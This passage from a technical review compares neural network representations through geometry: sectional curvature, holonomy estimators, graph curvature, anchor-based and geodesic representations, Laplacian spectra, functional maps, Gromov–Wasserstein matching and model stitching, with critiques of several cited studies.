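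The Gauss equation computes sectional curvature from the way a manifold bends in flat space. Rotate activation space so that its first m axes are tangent to the manifold at p. Near p, the other d − m coordinates are then functions of the first m. The first derivatives of these functions vanish at p, and their second derivatives, hᵢⱼ, measure how the manifold bends away from its tangent space. The sectional curvature for axes i and j is

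K = Σ (hᵢᵢhⱼⱼ − hᵢⱼ²),

where the sum runs over the d − m functions. The lowest part of a sphere has height (x₁² + x₂²)/2R, so h₁₁ and h₂₂ are both 1/R, h₁₂ is 0, and K = 1/R². A cylinder lying on its side has height x₁²/2R. It bends along x₁ but not along x₂, so h₂₂ is 0 and K is 0. For the saddle with height (x₁² − x₂²)/2, K is −1.

Equal curvature does not by itself make two manifolds the same. All invertible linear layers map a flat patch of inputs to another flat patch, so their curvature is zero everywhere. Yet the map that halves x₂ is at a spectral ratio distance of 0.5 from the map that leaves x₂ alone. In that example, the two patches could still be isometric if we matched their points differently. A standard textbook example rules this out too. It consists of two surfaces with coordinates u > 0 and v:

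(u cos v, u sin v, v) and (u cos v, u sin v, log u).

Both surfaces have Gaussian curvature K = −1/(1 + u²)². Since each value of u has its own curvature, an isometry would have to match points with equal u. But a small step in u has different lengths on the two surfaces, so no isometry exists. At u = 1, the pullback metrics are diag(1, 2) and diag(2, 1), and their spectral ratio distance is again 0.5. Two pullback metrics can therefore differ even when their curvatures agree, although a difference in curvature does prove that the metrics differ. Curvature also depends on scale, since tripling all activations divides it by 9.

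### Carrying an arrow around a loop

Parallel transport means carrying a tangent vector along a path without turning it within the surface. Along a geodesic, the vector keeps a constant angle to the direction of travel. For example, a walker starts on the equator at longitude 0° with an arrow pointing north, walks to the North Pole, then down the 90° east meridian to the equator, and then west along the equator to the start. The arrow points straight ahead on the first leg. On the second leg it points east, at right angles to the direction of travel, and it still points east on the third. It therefore returns pointing east instead of north, although the walker never turned it within the surface.

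The net rotation around a closed loop is the loop's holonomy. On a surface, it equals the total curvature inside the loop. The triangle on the globe covers an eighth of the sphere, an area of πR²/2, and multiplying this by the curvature K = 1/R² gives π/2, or 90°. On a flat sheet or a cylinder, an arrow returns from every loop unchanged. Around a small loop, the rotation is approximately K times the enclosed area, so a method for measuring holonomy can be tested by checking that doubling the loop's radius quadruples the rotation, as it should.

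### Two AlexNets

*Curvature-based Comparison of Two Neural Networks* (Yu, Long and Hopcroft, 2018) was an early attempt to compare curvature across networks. The researchers studied the last three layers (the sixth, seventh and eighth) of two AlexNets with the same design and similar accuracy, trained independently with different starting weights.

Estimating curvature at a point requires many activation vectors close to it, but those of ordinary photographs are too far apart. In the sixth layer, the activation vectors of two ImageNet photographs were about 320 apart on average. Yu and colleagues therefore made small changes to each photograph. They treated each of its three colour channels as a matrix, used the singular value decomposition to write the matrix as a sum of patterns, and deleted between 1 and 22 of the weakest patterns. The 22 choices for each channel give 22³ = 10,648 versions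 of each photograph. In the sixth layer, the activation vectors of these versions were less than 0.9 apart.

To estimate the manifold's dimension, Yu and colleagues counted the principal components needed to capture 90% of the variance among these nearby vectors. For 150 photographs of goldfish, the average was 11.8 in one network and 11.6 in the other at the sixth layer, 10.2 and 10.0 at the seventh, and 7.8 and 7.7 at the eighth. This agreement may be due more to the altered photographs than to the networks. Three whole numbers, one for each colour channel, specify each version of a photograph, so the versions form a three-dimensional grid. The deleted patterns are perpendicular to one another, so the grid makes a right-angle turn at every step and spreads over many more than three directions. Both networks received the same grid, and even networks with different features might spread it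 over a similar number of directions. It is also unclear what curvature means for a smooth surface fitted to such a jagged set of points.

Yu and colleagues estimated the second derivatives and used the Gauss equation to compute the curvatures. They did not know which tangent directions in one network corresponded to which in the other, so they sorted each network's curvatures from largest to smallest and divided one list by the other, entry by entry. They then fitted a straight line to the ratios and used the line's value at the middle of the list as the similarity score. A score near 1 counts as a match. The table shows the share of goldfish photographs that scored between 0.8 and 1.2.

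| Layer | Riemann tensor entries | Sectional curvatures |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth | 66% | 30% |
| Seventh | 56% | 26% |
| Eighth | 42% | 14% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the two networks' curvatures are nearly the same for most images, and that the networks extract the same features from these images but different features from the rest. The table shows a majority matching only for the Riemann tensor in the sixth and seventh layers. In every layer, most images did not match in sectional curvature.

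The score can also be high when two manifolds curve differently. Sorting discards the directions in which each manifold curves, so manifolds that curve along unrelated directions can produce identical lists. A least-squares line passes through the mean of the data, which makes the score almost equal to the average ratio. Ratios that fall steadily from 1.5 to 0.5 would therefore score 1, although few of the curvatures agree. In other respects the score is too strict, because it depends on scale. Activation vectors in the sixth layer had average lengths of 270 and 249, and that difference in scale alone would change every curvature by a factor of 0.85 or 1.18. Yu and colleagues also give no baseline, such as the score for two different photographs, so we can't tell whether 66% indicates shared geometry.

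Later work compared how curvature changes across layers instead of matching two networks at a point. Kaufman and Azencot (2023), in *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds*, measured how far image manifolds deviate from flatness in their principal directions. In trained convolutional classifiers, curvature rose steeply through the first layers, stayed level for a long stretch and rose again near the end. In untrained networks, it flattened out. The pattern held across several architectures and datasets, and the difference in curvature between the last two layers correlated strongly with how well a network generalised. Networks with the same curvature profile can still differ in geometry, since their average curvature can match at each depth while their manifolds curve at different inputs.

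### Representation holonomy

Holonomy avoids the need to match tangent directions across networks, because each network's loop begins and ends at the same input. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Gauge-Invariant Representation Holonomy*, proposed a way to estimate it from activation vectors. "Gauge-invariant" means that the result does not depend on the layer's basis. The method moves the input around a small circle and measures how much the surrounding activations rotate. It has five steps:

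1. Whiten the activations of a pool of images. (The experiments only rescale each unit to mean 0 and variance 1.)
2. Place 12 inputs on a circle around a test image, in a plane fitted to similar training images.
3. For each pair of successive inputs, find the k pool images whose activation vectors are closest to the midpoint between the two inputs' activation vectors, and subtract a weighted mean.
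4. Keep the q directions of greatest spread, and find the rotation that best aligns the neighbours at the first input with the neighbours at the second. This is a Procrustes problem without reflections.
5. Multiply the 12 rotations together to get a single rotation H.

The holonomy score is ‖H − I‖/(2√d), where d is the layer's width. It is 0 if H leaves every direction unchanged and 1 if H reverses all of them.

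Sevetlidis and Pavlidis report that the score grows with the radius of the circle, is related to robustness, and distinguishes networks that are nearly identical according to CKA. Holonomy would add something important to the comparison of networks if this were correct, but the method as printed cannot detect any rotation.

### The printed estimator is always zero

The problem is in the fourth step. Let X be the matrix of neighbours at the first input and Y the matrix at the second. In the main text, X and Y consist of the same pool images with the same mean subtracted, and Sevetlidis and Pavlidis explicitly set X = Y. The algorithm in their appendix does the same, and they say that its steps match their code.

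The rotation that best aligns a set of points with itself is the identity. In the Procrustes solution given earlier, XᵀY becomes XᵀX, a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Its singular value decomposition USVᵀ has U = V, so the best rotation is UVᵀ = I. The weights that Sevetlidis and Pavlidis give to the neighbours do not change this. Every step around the circle therefore contributes the identity, so H is the identity and the score is exactly 0 for every network, layer and radius. The only exception is when the neighbours do not vary in all q directions, because the rotation in the unused directions is then arbitrary and unrelated to the network's geometry. This argument uses only the printed formulas and does not come from a published critique.

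The paper's proof that linear layers have zero holonomy has the same problem. The proof relies on X and Y coinciding, which is also true of nonlinear layers, and never uses linearity.

The reported scores are not exactly zero, but most are small enough to be rounding errors. Neural network software usually stores numbers in single precision, with a relative error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for each operation, and the estimator performs many operations. The radius in the table is that of the circle of inputs.

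| Setting | Reported score |
|---|---|
| MNIST, first hidden layer, radius 0.10 | 6.42 × 10⁻⁷ |
| CIFAR-10, four training methods, radius 0.10 | 3.04 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.74 × 10⁻⁷ |
| MNIST, same image at all points (radius 0) | 3.08 × 10⁻⁷ |
| MNIST, radius 0.001 to 0.020 | 2.37 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.45 × 10⁻⁷ |
| MNIST, separate neighbours for X and Y | 0.222 |

In the MNIST layer, which has 512 units, a score of 6.42 × 10⁻⁷ would correspond to an angle of about 0.001° if H rotated a single plane. The loop of radius 0 never leaves its starting image, so its holonomy must be zero, but it scored higher than five loops of nonzero radius in the same network.

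In the last row, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis chose separate neighbours for the two inputs, so X and Y were no longer the same. The score rose by a factor of about 350,000, to 0.222. They regard this as evidence that a stable estimate needs shared neighbours, but this is also the only variant they report in which the estimator had two different sets of points to align. The new score does not measure holonomy either, because corresponding rows of X and Y now belong to unrelated images. With the default settings, a random rotation of the 64 retained directions would score about 0.25.

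### The evidence for a real signal

To support their estimator, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis report several results, including a control experiment in which they removed the nonlinearities from a network. The score fell to 9.57 × 10⁻⁹, far below those of ordinary networks. However, the appendix table for this control gives a mean of 3.32 × 10⁻⁷, which is about 35 times higher and similar to the scores of trained nonlinear networks. The two figures can't both describe the same experiment, and only the smaller one supports the method.

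Another is that the score grows with the radius. On MNIST the growth is consistent across random seeds, but most of the score does not depend on the radius. In the first hidden layer, the fitted slope accounts for about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ of the score at radius 0.10, so roughly three quarters of the score would remain at radius zero. On CIFAR-10, the confidence interval for the slope at small radii includes zero. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis also predict that holonomy shrinks in proportion to the radius, but rotation caused by curvature should shrink with the square of the radius.

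The hardest result to dismiss compares two small convolutional networks trained on MNIST. One was built so that shifting the image shifts its features by the same amount, while the other used pooling and zero padding, which disrupt this relation. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis moved one digit around a square of one-pixel steps and obtained scores of 8.41 × 10⁻⁷ for the first network and 2.99 × 10⁻⁴ for the second. The printed formula gives zero for both networks, and the second score is too large to be ordinary rounding error. The code may differ from the printed algorithm, or the second network's features may have left some of the q directions almost empty, which would make the rotation in those directions unstable. They write that they release their code but give no address for it, so readers can't check which explanation is right.

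Rounding errors can also differ systematically between networks. A perturbation bound in the paper's appendix shows that small errors can change the estimated rotation more when singular values are close together. A layer or training method that produces such singular values could therefore have consistently higher scores without any holonomy. This could explain why scores differ between layers and training methods, but nobody has tested it.

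The evidence that holonomy distinguishes networks with high CKA is weak even if we accept the scores. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis aligned MNIST activations by Procrustes analysis, obtained a CKA of 0.987 and reported that holonomy "remains nonzero", but they do not give different holonomy scores for the two sets of activations. They also report that the activations differed by only 2.19 × 10⁻⁸ after alignment. Activation matrices that match this closely would ordinarily have a CKA of almost exactly 1, which is hard to reconcile with the reported 0.987.

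The evidence for a link with robustness comes from 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with four training methods and five seeds for each. The score correlated at about 0.8 with accuracy under adversarial attack. After controlling for accuracy on unaltered images, the correlation fell to 0.22 for one attack and 0.28 for another, and to 0.03 for accuracy on corrupted images. With 20 networks, such a correlation must exceed about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level. The adversarially trained networks classified only 12% of unaltered images correctly, close to the 10% expected from guessing, but 68% of images altered by one of the attacks. An attack should make classification harder, so this suggests a fault in training or testing. These networks also account for much of the original correlation.

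A corrected estimator would need two different sets of points with matching rows. For example, it could apply the same small changes to the inputs at both ends of each step and record how the activations respond. Each row would then describe the same change in X and Y, and the best rotation between them would reflect how the network's response rotates from one input to the next. Linear layers would score zero because their response is the same everywhere. Until someone tests such an estimator, the published scores don't show that networks with similar activations have different holonomy.

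### Transport with Jacobians

Holonomy computed from derivatives instead of neighbouring images does grow with the area of the loop. Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, applied this method to Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. The loops lie in the activation space of one layer, and Richards measured the geometry that the next layer induces there.

Two directions d₁ and d₂ span the plane of a loop. At each point on the loop, the Jacobian J of the next layer maps them to Jd₁ and Jd₂, which span a tangent plane in that layer's output. Richards carries an arrow to the next point by projecting it onto the next tangent plane. Repeating this around the loop gives a 2 × 2 matrix T, and the rotation angle is computed from the antisymmetric part of T. When Richards varied the radius of eight loops, the angle grew as the radius to a power between 1.99 and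 2.01, as expected from curvature.

Richards used the method to test whether holonomy is concentrated in meaningful directions. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe each activation vector with a small number of features from a large dictionary. Before seeing the data, Richards predicted that planes spanned by two active features would have more holonomy per unit area than planes spanned by one active and one inactive feature. Across 390 text passages, planes with two active features instead had about 26% less holonomy (95% confidence interval: 14% to 36%).

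The size of this difference depends on how the method calculates the angle. T describes an arrow by its coordinates along d₁ and d₂, which may have unequal lengths or not be perpendicular after the Jacobian maps them. If the induced metric on the plane is diag(4, 1), a small rotation by θ produces off-diagonal entries of 2θ and −θ/2 in T, and the formula gives an angle of 1.25θ. Planes that the network stretches unevenly therefore appear to have more holonomy than they do. Richards found that differences in how much the transport distorts the arrows accounted for 40% of the variation in the comparison, and regards this as a possible explanation of the result. Using two perpendicular unit vectors in the tangent plane would remove the bias.

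The experiment covers a single model, so it doesn't show whether two networks have similar holonomy. Using the same loops in input space for both networks would allow that comparison. At each input, the method would give one number per network for the same plane, without the sorting that weakened the AlexNet study.

### Curvature on nearest-neighbour graphs

Researchers who have only activation vectors can avoid derivatives by connecting each vector to its nearest neighbours and measuring the curvature of the resulting graph. The usual measures are modelled on Ricci curvature, which for a direction u adds up the sectional curvatures K(u, v) over the m − 1 perpendicular directions v. On a manifold with positive Ricci curvature, small balls around two nearby points are closer together on average than their centres. Ollivier's version for graphs replaces the balls with the neighbours of two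 connected points x and y:

κ(x, y) = 1 − W(x, y)/d(x, y).

Here d is the distance between x and y, and W is the average distance that mass must travel to turn an even spread over the neighbours of x into an even spread over the neighbours of y.

If four points are all connected to one another, any two of them share two neighbours, so only a third of the mass has to move, by one step. This gives W = 1/3 and κ = 2/3. If instead x and y are connected and each has two other neighbours, with no further links between the two groups, some of the mass must cross from one group to the other. This gives W = 5/3 and κ = −2/3. Curvature is thus positive within tightly connected groups and negative on the bridges between them.

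Hehl, von Renesse and Weber (2025), in *Neural Feature Geometry Evolves as Discrete Ricci Flow*, used these graphs to follow data through the layers of more than 20,000 small feedforward networks, each trained to separate two classes. Ricci flow shrinks regions of positive curvature and expands regions of negative curvature. To test whether networks do something similar, they correlated the curvature around each input with the change in distance to its neighbours in the next layer. A negative correlation matches Ricci flow. On image data, the average correlations ranged from −0.27 to −0.76, depending on the dataset and network size, and between 73% and 99% of inputs had negative correlations.

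Some of this effect could occur without learning. Points in a tightly connected group have many alternative routes between them, so losing one link barely changes their distance along the graph, whereas losing a bridge between groups can greatly increase the distance between points on either side. Any disturbance of the graph might therefore produce a negative correlation. Training still seems to matter, because the correlations became sharply more negative early in training and levelled off or rose once test accuracy stabilised. A control with randomly altered graphs would show how much of the effect is due to training.

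Each result is an average over 50 networks with different starting weights, with standard deviations mostly around 0.1 or less. Independently trained networks therefore changed their graphs in a similar way on average. Hehl and colleagues did not compare networks in pairs, so it is unknown whether two networks give the same inputs positive or negative curvature.

Torbati, Gaebler and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry matters*, used graph curvature to compare representations. They studied 100 computer-generated faces, which 2,710 people had judged by picking the odd one out of three. Some people saw still images, and others saw rotating heads. The study compared these judgements, the face-recognition network VGG-Face, and a version of VGG-Face trained to predict the judgements. Torbati and colleagues computed the curvature of every link in each graph and measured the Wasserstein distance between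 the resulting distributions.

| Compared | Still images | Rotating heads |
|---|---|---|
| People and adapted network | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| People and original VGG-Face | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Adapted and original network | 0.12 | 0.07 |

For still images, the adapted network was much closer to people than the original was. For rotating heads, Torbati and colleagues conclude that it moved back towards the original VGG-Face, even though it predicted people's choices almost as well as before. The table shows that it did move closer to the original, but it was still at least as close to people. A second measure, based on how heat would spread through the graphs, put it slightly closer to people (1.69) than to the original (1.79). Neither measure supports the claim that, for rotating heads, the adapted network was closer to the original than to people.

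Comparing distributions, like sorting the AlexNets' curvatures, ignores which faces the curvature belongs to. Two representations could group the faces in completely different ways and still have identical distributions. The heat measure keeps track of individual faces. One of the two networks in this study is also an adaptation of the other, so their similarity is weak evidence about networks trained independently.

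## Comparing geodesic distances and Laplacian spectra

Curvature describes a manifold near one input at a time. Geodesic distances describe the same intrinsic geometry over longer ranges.

Suppose one network places cats 2 units from dogs, dogs 3 from trucks, and cats 4 from trucks. A second network swaps the positions of dogs and trucks, so cats are now 4 from dogs and 2 from trucks, while dogs and trucks are still 3 apart. The three points form the same shape in both networks, but the networks differ when we compare them input by input, because cats are closest to dogs in one and to trucks in the other. Procrustes distance, CKA and the point-by-point comparison of pullback metrics all compare networks input by input, whereas distributions of curvature can only show whether the shapes match. A match in shape is weaker evidence of shared features, but researchers can look for one even when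 the networks never received the same inputs.

### Describing inputs by anchors

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, compared the same inputs without aligning any units. They chose a fixed set of inputs a₁, …, aₖ, called anchors, and described every other input x by its similarity to them:

cos(φ(x), φ(a₁)), …, cos(φ(x), φ(aₖ)).

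This list is the relative representation of x. Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve angles, so they leave the list unchanged. In the two-unit layer used earlier, with A and B as anchors, C has the relative representation (0.89, 0.45) both before and after the rotation. Halving unit 1 and doubling unit 2 changes it to (0.45, 0.89). Shifts also change the list, so the method relies on the activations being roughly centred.

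Moschella and colleagues tested the method on FastText and Word2Vec, two sets of word vectors trained on different text. They used 300 words as anchors and tried to find each of about 20,000 words in the other set. They scored the search by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the right word, so it is 1 if the right word always comes first and 0.2 if it always comes fifth. The score was 0.00 with the original coordinates, but relative representations raised it to 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other. The words' neighbourhoods matched less well, since only about five or six of a word's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both sets.

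They also joined parts of different networks by training the later part of an image classifier on one network's relative representations, then giving it another network's without further training. On CIFAR-100 photographs in 20 broad categories, the joined networks scored 53% to 85%, compared with 80% to 92% for parts from the same network. On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, they scored 31% to 62%, compared with 73% to 82%. The angles these networks share are therefore enough to separate broad categories, but joining the networks loses much of the detail that finer classes require.

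### Geodesic distances measured at the output

Cosines depend on the extrinsic geometry, so a flat sheet and a rolled one have different relative representations. In *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025) replaced the cosines with approximate geodesic distances. They assume that networks trained on similar data parametrise the same manifold. For example, two autoencoders may use different codes for an image, but their decoders map those codes onto the same manifold of images.

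Let D be a decoder and J its Jacobian at a code z. The pullback metric JᵀJ measures a small change in z by how far the decoded image moves. MSA pulls a metric back from a layer to the inputs, whereas JᵀJ is pulled back from the output to the layer. If the decoders of two networks produce the same manifold of images, the geodesic distance between two codes is the length of the shortest path on that manifold between their decoded images, so both networks give the same distance for the same pair of images.

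Finding the shortest path for every input and anchor would take too long. Yu, Inal and colleagues instead draw a straight line between the two codes, divide it into N steps with end points γ₀, …, γ_N, decode each point and add up the distances between successive outputs:

ℓ = ‖D(γ₁) − D(γ₀)‖ + … + ‖D(γ_N) − D(γ_{N−1})‖.

For small steps, ℓ is at least as long as the geodesic. On 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, eight steps were enough for a rank correlation of about 0.99 or higher with geodesic distances found by optimisation. However, ℓ is less invariant than the geodesic distance. It stays the same if a linear map relates the two networks' codes, because the map carries straight lines to straight lines, but a nonlinear map can bend them, so ℓ can differ even when the geodesic distances agree.

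Yu, Inal and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders, starting from different random weights, on MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. With a few anchors, the new representations matched nearly all of 10,000 test images across the two networks, more reliably than cosines did. Five anchors were enough to match the images, fit a linear map between the two networks' codes, and decode one network's codes with the other's decoder almost perfectly.

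This success is weaker evidence of shared features than it may seem, because the exact pullback distance is a property of the data. In *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) proved that this distance is the same for any two models that provide smooth, one-to-one coordinates on the data manifold, whatever their architecture, loss or training data. It is therefore useful for matching inputs, but we can't use it to determine which of two good autoencoders has features more like those of a third. The straight lines do depend on each network's codes, but with a single step ℓ is just the distance between two reconstructed images, which is close to the distance between the originals. Comparison with a baseline that uses only the distance between the originals would show how much the codes contribute.

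Classifiers don't reconstruct their inputs, so agreement between them is more informative. Yu, Inal and colleagues compared ResNet-50, two vision transformers and DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels. They gave each network a new output, either an ordinary classifier or one called Diet, which learns to recognise each training image as its own class. They measured distances between Diet's outputs as angles. The table shows averages over pairs of networks with 500 anchors. Retrieval is the mean reciprocal rank for finding the same image in the other network, and accuracy is for classifiers trained on one network's relative representations and applied to another's.

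| Images | Retrieval: cosine | Retrieval: classifier | Retrieval: Diet | Accuracy: cosine | Accuracy: classifier | Accuracy: Diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.080 | 0.019 | 0.189 | 90.7% | 95.5% | 91.5% |
| CUB (bird species) | 0.089 | 0.156 | 0.327 | 53.1% | 59.5% | 55.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.131 | 38.4% | 59.0% | 41.6% |

The paper's main retrieval scores are higher, at 0.387 for Diet on CIFAR-10. To obtain them, Yu, Inal and colleagues averaged the similarity between image i in one network and image j in the other with the similarity between j in the first and i in the second. This averaging requires knowing which images correspond, which is what retrieval is supposed to find out, so the table uses the scores without it.

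Distances based on the classifier gave the best accuracy on all three datasets but the worst retrieval on two of them. A classifier's output places images of the same class close together, which lets another network's classifier recognise the class but isn't enough to find an individual image. High accuracy after joining two networks therefore doesn't show that their geometry matches within each class.

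### The Laplacian of a neighbour graph

With activation vectors alone, researchers can again use a nearest-neighbour graph. Let W be the matrix of edge weights, with zeros where there is no edge, and let M be the diagonal matrix whose entries are the total weights at each point. The normalised graph Laplacian is

L = I − M^(−½) W M^(−½).

The Laplacian's eigenvectors are patterns of values over the points, and each eigenvalue measures how sharply its pattern changes between neighbours. The sorted list of eigenvalues is the spectrum. Three points connected in a row have the spectrum 0, 1, 2, while three points all connected to one another have 0, 1.5, 1.5. Renaming the points does not change the spectrum, so it does not show which input is at which point.

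The corresponding operator on a smooth manifold is the Laplace–Beltrami operator, whose formula contains only the Riemannian metric and derivatives along the manifold. Isometric manifolds therefore have the same spectrum. For example, a closed curve of length s has the eigenvalues 0 and (2πj/s)² for j = 1, 2, …, whether it is a perfect circle or a tangled loop. For suitable graphs, the graph Laplacian's spectrum approaches the manifold's as the sample grows.

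On a finite sample, rotations and shifts don't change the graph, but bending may. The edges of the rolled sheet described earlier are 0.28 apart in a straight line. If neighbouring points in the sample are further apart than that, the graph will connect the two edges and the tube will appear closed. Like MSA, a graph with equal edge weights also fails to detect local magnification, because enlarging a small region equally in all directions doesn't change which points in it are neighbours.

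Two manifolds with different spectra are not isometric, but manifolds with the same spectrum can still have different shapes. In 1966 Mark Kac asked whether one can hear the shape of a drum, meaning whether the spectrum of a flat region determines its shape. *112 years of listening to Riemannian manifolds* (2024) recounts that Kac already knew that the spectrum determines the region's area and perimeter. Gordon, Webb and Wolpert (1992), in *One cannot hear the shape of a drum*, answered his question by constructing two regions of different shapes with the same spectrum. Both of their regions are flat, but *Isospectral manifolds with different local geometries* constructs manifolds with equal spectra whose geometry differs even in small patches.

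### Heat traces

Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and colleagues (2019), in *The Shape of Data*, turned the spectrum into a distance between networks. Imagine placing one unit of heat at a point of the graph and letting it spread for a time t. Some fraction remains at that point. Adding up these fractions over all starting points gives the heat trace,

h(t) = e^(−λ₁t) + e^(−λ₂t) + … + e^(−λₙt),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of L. At t = 0 the trace equals the number of points. Small values of t reflect local structure, and as t grows the trace approaches the number of separate pieces in the graph. At t = 1 it is about 1.50 for the three points in a row and 1.45 for the triangle. The distance between two graphs is the largest value of

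e^(−2(t + 1/t)) |h₁(t) − h₂(t)|

over all t. The first factor peaks at t = 1 and is negligible outside the range from 0.1 to 10, so intermediate scales dominate.

Tsitsulin and colleagues trained ten VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from different random weights. The distance from each layer to the last followed a similar pattern in all ten. They also found that during training, VGG-16's last layer moved closer to the last layer of a trained ResNet-20, even though the layers have 512 and 64 units respectively and ResNet-20 has about 50 times fewer parameters. They take this to suggest that the two networks have a similar final structure.

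That structure may be only a set of clusters. A trained classifier groups the images of each class together, and two graphs with ten tight clusters will have similar heat traces even if the clusters contain different classes. This is because the heat trace doesn't record the class or identity of any point. The same property is an advantage when there are no common inputs. For word vectors in 16 languages, distances computed without a dictionary to connect the vocabularies were smaller between related languages.

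### Functional maps

The eigenvectors keep the information that the spectrum discards, since each one assigns a value to every input. *Latent Functional Maps* (Fumero, Maiorca et al., 2024) uses them to compare networks through functions on the inputs. A slowly varying function on a graph is approximately a weighted sum of the first k eigenvectors. If we know which points of two graphs correspond, we can carry the function from one graph to the other and write it as a weighted sum of the second graph's eigenvectors. A k × k matrix C converts the first list of weights into the second. For isometric manifolds, C maps each eigenvector to one with the same eigenvalue, so if no eigenvalue repeats, C is diagonal with entries of 1 or −1.

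Fumero and colleagues estimate C from a few anchors. For each anchor, they compute a function that gives every point's distance from it. They then choose the C that best maps these functions from one graph to the other, with a penalty for mixing eigenvectors that have different eigenvalues. They use C to match each remaining point to one in the other graph, and they treat two representations as similar if CᵀC is close to diagonal.

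This score is a weaker test of isometry than it appears. If we know the true correspondence and use all n eigenvectors, C is a product of orthogonal matrices, so CᵀC is the identity and any two layers score a perfect 1, whatever their geometry. The score is informative only because Fumero and colleagues keep just the first few eigenvectors, usually 50 for a few thousand points. It then tests whether patterns that vary slowly on one graph also vary slowly on the other, which can be true even if the graphs aren't isometric.

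In another test, Fumero and colleagues moved all the images of one class further from the rest in activation space. CKA fell, while their score stayed high. The class moved as a block, so its images kept the same neighbours within the class, and a linear classifier could still separate it. The score is therefore better suited to comparing neighbourhoods than distances between classes.

The matches are more useful than the score when there are few anchors. The table gives mean reciprocal ranks for FastText and Word2Vec, and for photographs of birds represented by different vision models.

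| Method | Words, 5 anchors | Words, 300 anchors | Birds, 5 anchors | Birds, 250 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative representations | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Rotation fitted to the anchors | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Rotation fitted to matches from the functional map | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.34 |

For words, the functional map needs only five known pairs, so the two graphs constrain each other very strongly. It helps much less for birds, and with 250 known pairs it adds almost nothing. Fumero and colleagues also tried the method without any known pairs, using only properties of each graph, and say that this case needs further work.

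### Gromov–Wasserstein distance

The Gromov–Wasserstein distance requires no known pairs at all. It searches for the matching between two sets of points that best preserves the distances within each set. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) credits it to Mémoli and describes it as a search for the correspondence closest to an isometry. Let d₁(i, k) be the distance between points i and k in one set, and d₂(j, l) the distance between points j and l in the other. A coupling π divides the weight of each point i among the points of the other set, with the share πᵢⱼ going to point j. The squared distance is the smallest value of

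Σ |d₁(i, k) − d₂(j, l)|² πᵢⱼ πₖₗ,

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. (Some definitions include a constant factor.)

In the example with cats, dogs and trucks, each point has weight 1/3. Matching every class with itself changes the cat–dog distance from 2 to 4 and the cat–truck distance from 4 to 2, while the dog–truck distance stays at 3. The sum counts each pair in both orders, so it is 2 × (4 + 4)/9, or about 1.78. Matching dogs with trucks and trucks with dogs preserves all three distances, so the sum and the Gromov–Wasserstein distance are both 0. If the second network's distances were instead 2, 3 and 5, the best matching would leave a single error of 1, and the sum would be 2/9.

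The Gromov–Wasserstein distance can thus be small even when two networks place different classes at the same positions. But the method also matches points in one network's representation to points in the other's, and researchers who know the true matching can check the result. If the method recovers the true matching, the distances between inputs are similar enough across the networks to identify the inputs without labels. This is much stronger evidence of shared geometry than a small distance alone.

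*It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025) applies this check to 32 vision models and 27 language models. On problems with ten items, which allow 3,628,800 one-to-one matchings, the best matching was well above chance for most combinations of models. On larger problems, the search succeeded for only some combinations. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares 27 networks with people's judgements of how similar objects are. CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, matched people's judgements at the level of individual objects, but SimCLR, which learns from images alone, did not.

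A failure to recover the true matching is harder to interpret, because the shape may have symmetries. If cats and dogs are 2 apart and both are 3 from trucks, swapping cats and dogs preserves every distance, so no method based on distances can tell them apart. Syrota and colleagues proved that, for the pullback distance, the true matching is the only perfect one if and only if no rearrangement of the data manifold, apart from leaving every point in place, preserves both the distances and the distribution of the data. Data spread evenly over a sphere fail this condition, because every rotation preserves both. Adding three bumps of different sizes to the distribution is enough to meet the condition, provided they are placed so that no rotation or reflection preserves all three.

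Syrota and colleagues also proved that almost all distributions meet the condition, in the sense that an arbitrarily small change can remove a symmetry. In practice, a near-symmetry can still cause errors. If the distance from cats to trucks is 3 and the distance from dogs to trucks is 3.01, the right matching is unique, but a little noise can make the wrong one look better. The search can also stop at a matching that is only locally optimal.

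### What stitching can hide

Model stitching tests whether the later layers of one network can work with activations from another. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015. Researchers freeze the early layers of a sender network and the later layers of a receiver network, then train a small map, usually linear, to connect them. If the combined network is as accurate as the original receiver, they count the two layers as compatible.

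A linear map can stretch as well as rotate, so successful stitching doesn't show that two layers have the same distances. Training the stitch to give correct answers allows even larger differences. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that a late layer of one small ResNet could often feed a much earlier layer of another with high accuracy. They suspect that the stitch produces activations that differ from those the receiver normally gets but lead to similar answers.

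Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested this in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* with networks that could not have learned the same features. They trained a sender to recognise plain patches of colour and a receiver to recognise grey handwritten digits. With a stitch trained to assign each colour to a digit class, the stitched network classified colours with 100% accuracy at every layer they tried. In another experiment, the sender was trained on ImageNet and the receiver on recordings of birdsong. When stitched just before the last layer, the two networks classified images from ten ImageNet classes with 88% accuracy, compared with the receiver's 78% on birdsong.

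They also replaced the sender with random noise arranged in clusters, one for each class. In an ImageNet network, the noise gave less than 5% accuracy at the two earliest positions and 97% or more from the third on. When they stitched a digit classifier to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8, the stitched network again matched the original's accuracy, especially in the later layers.

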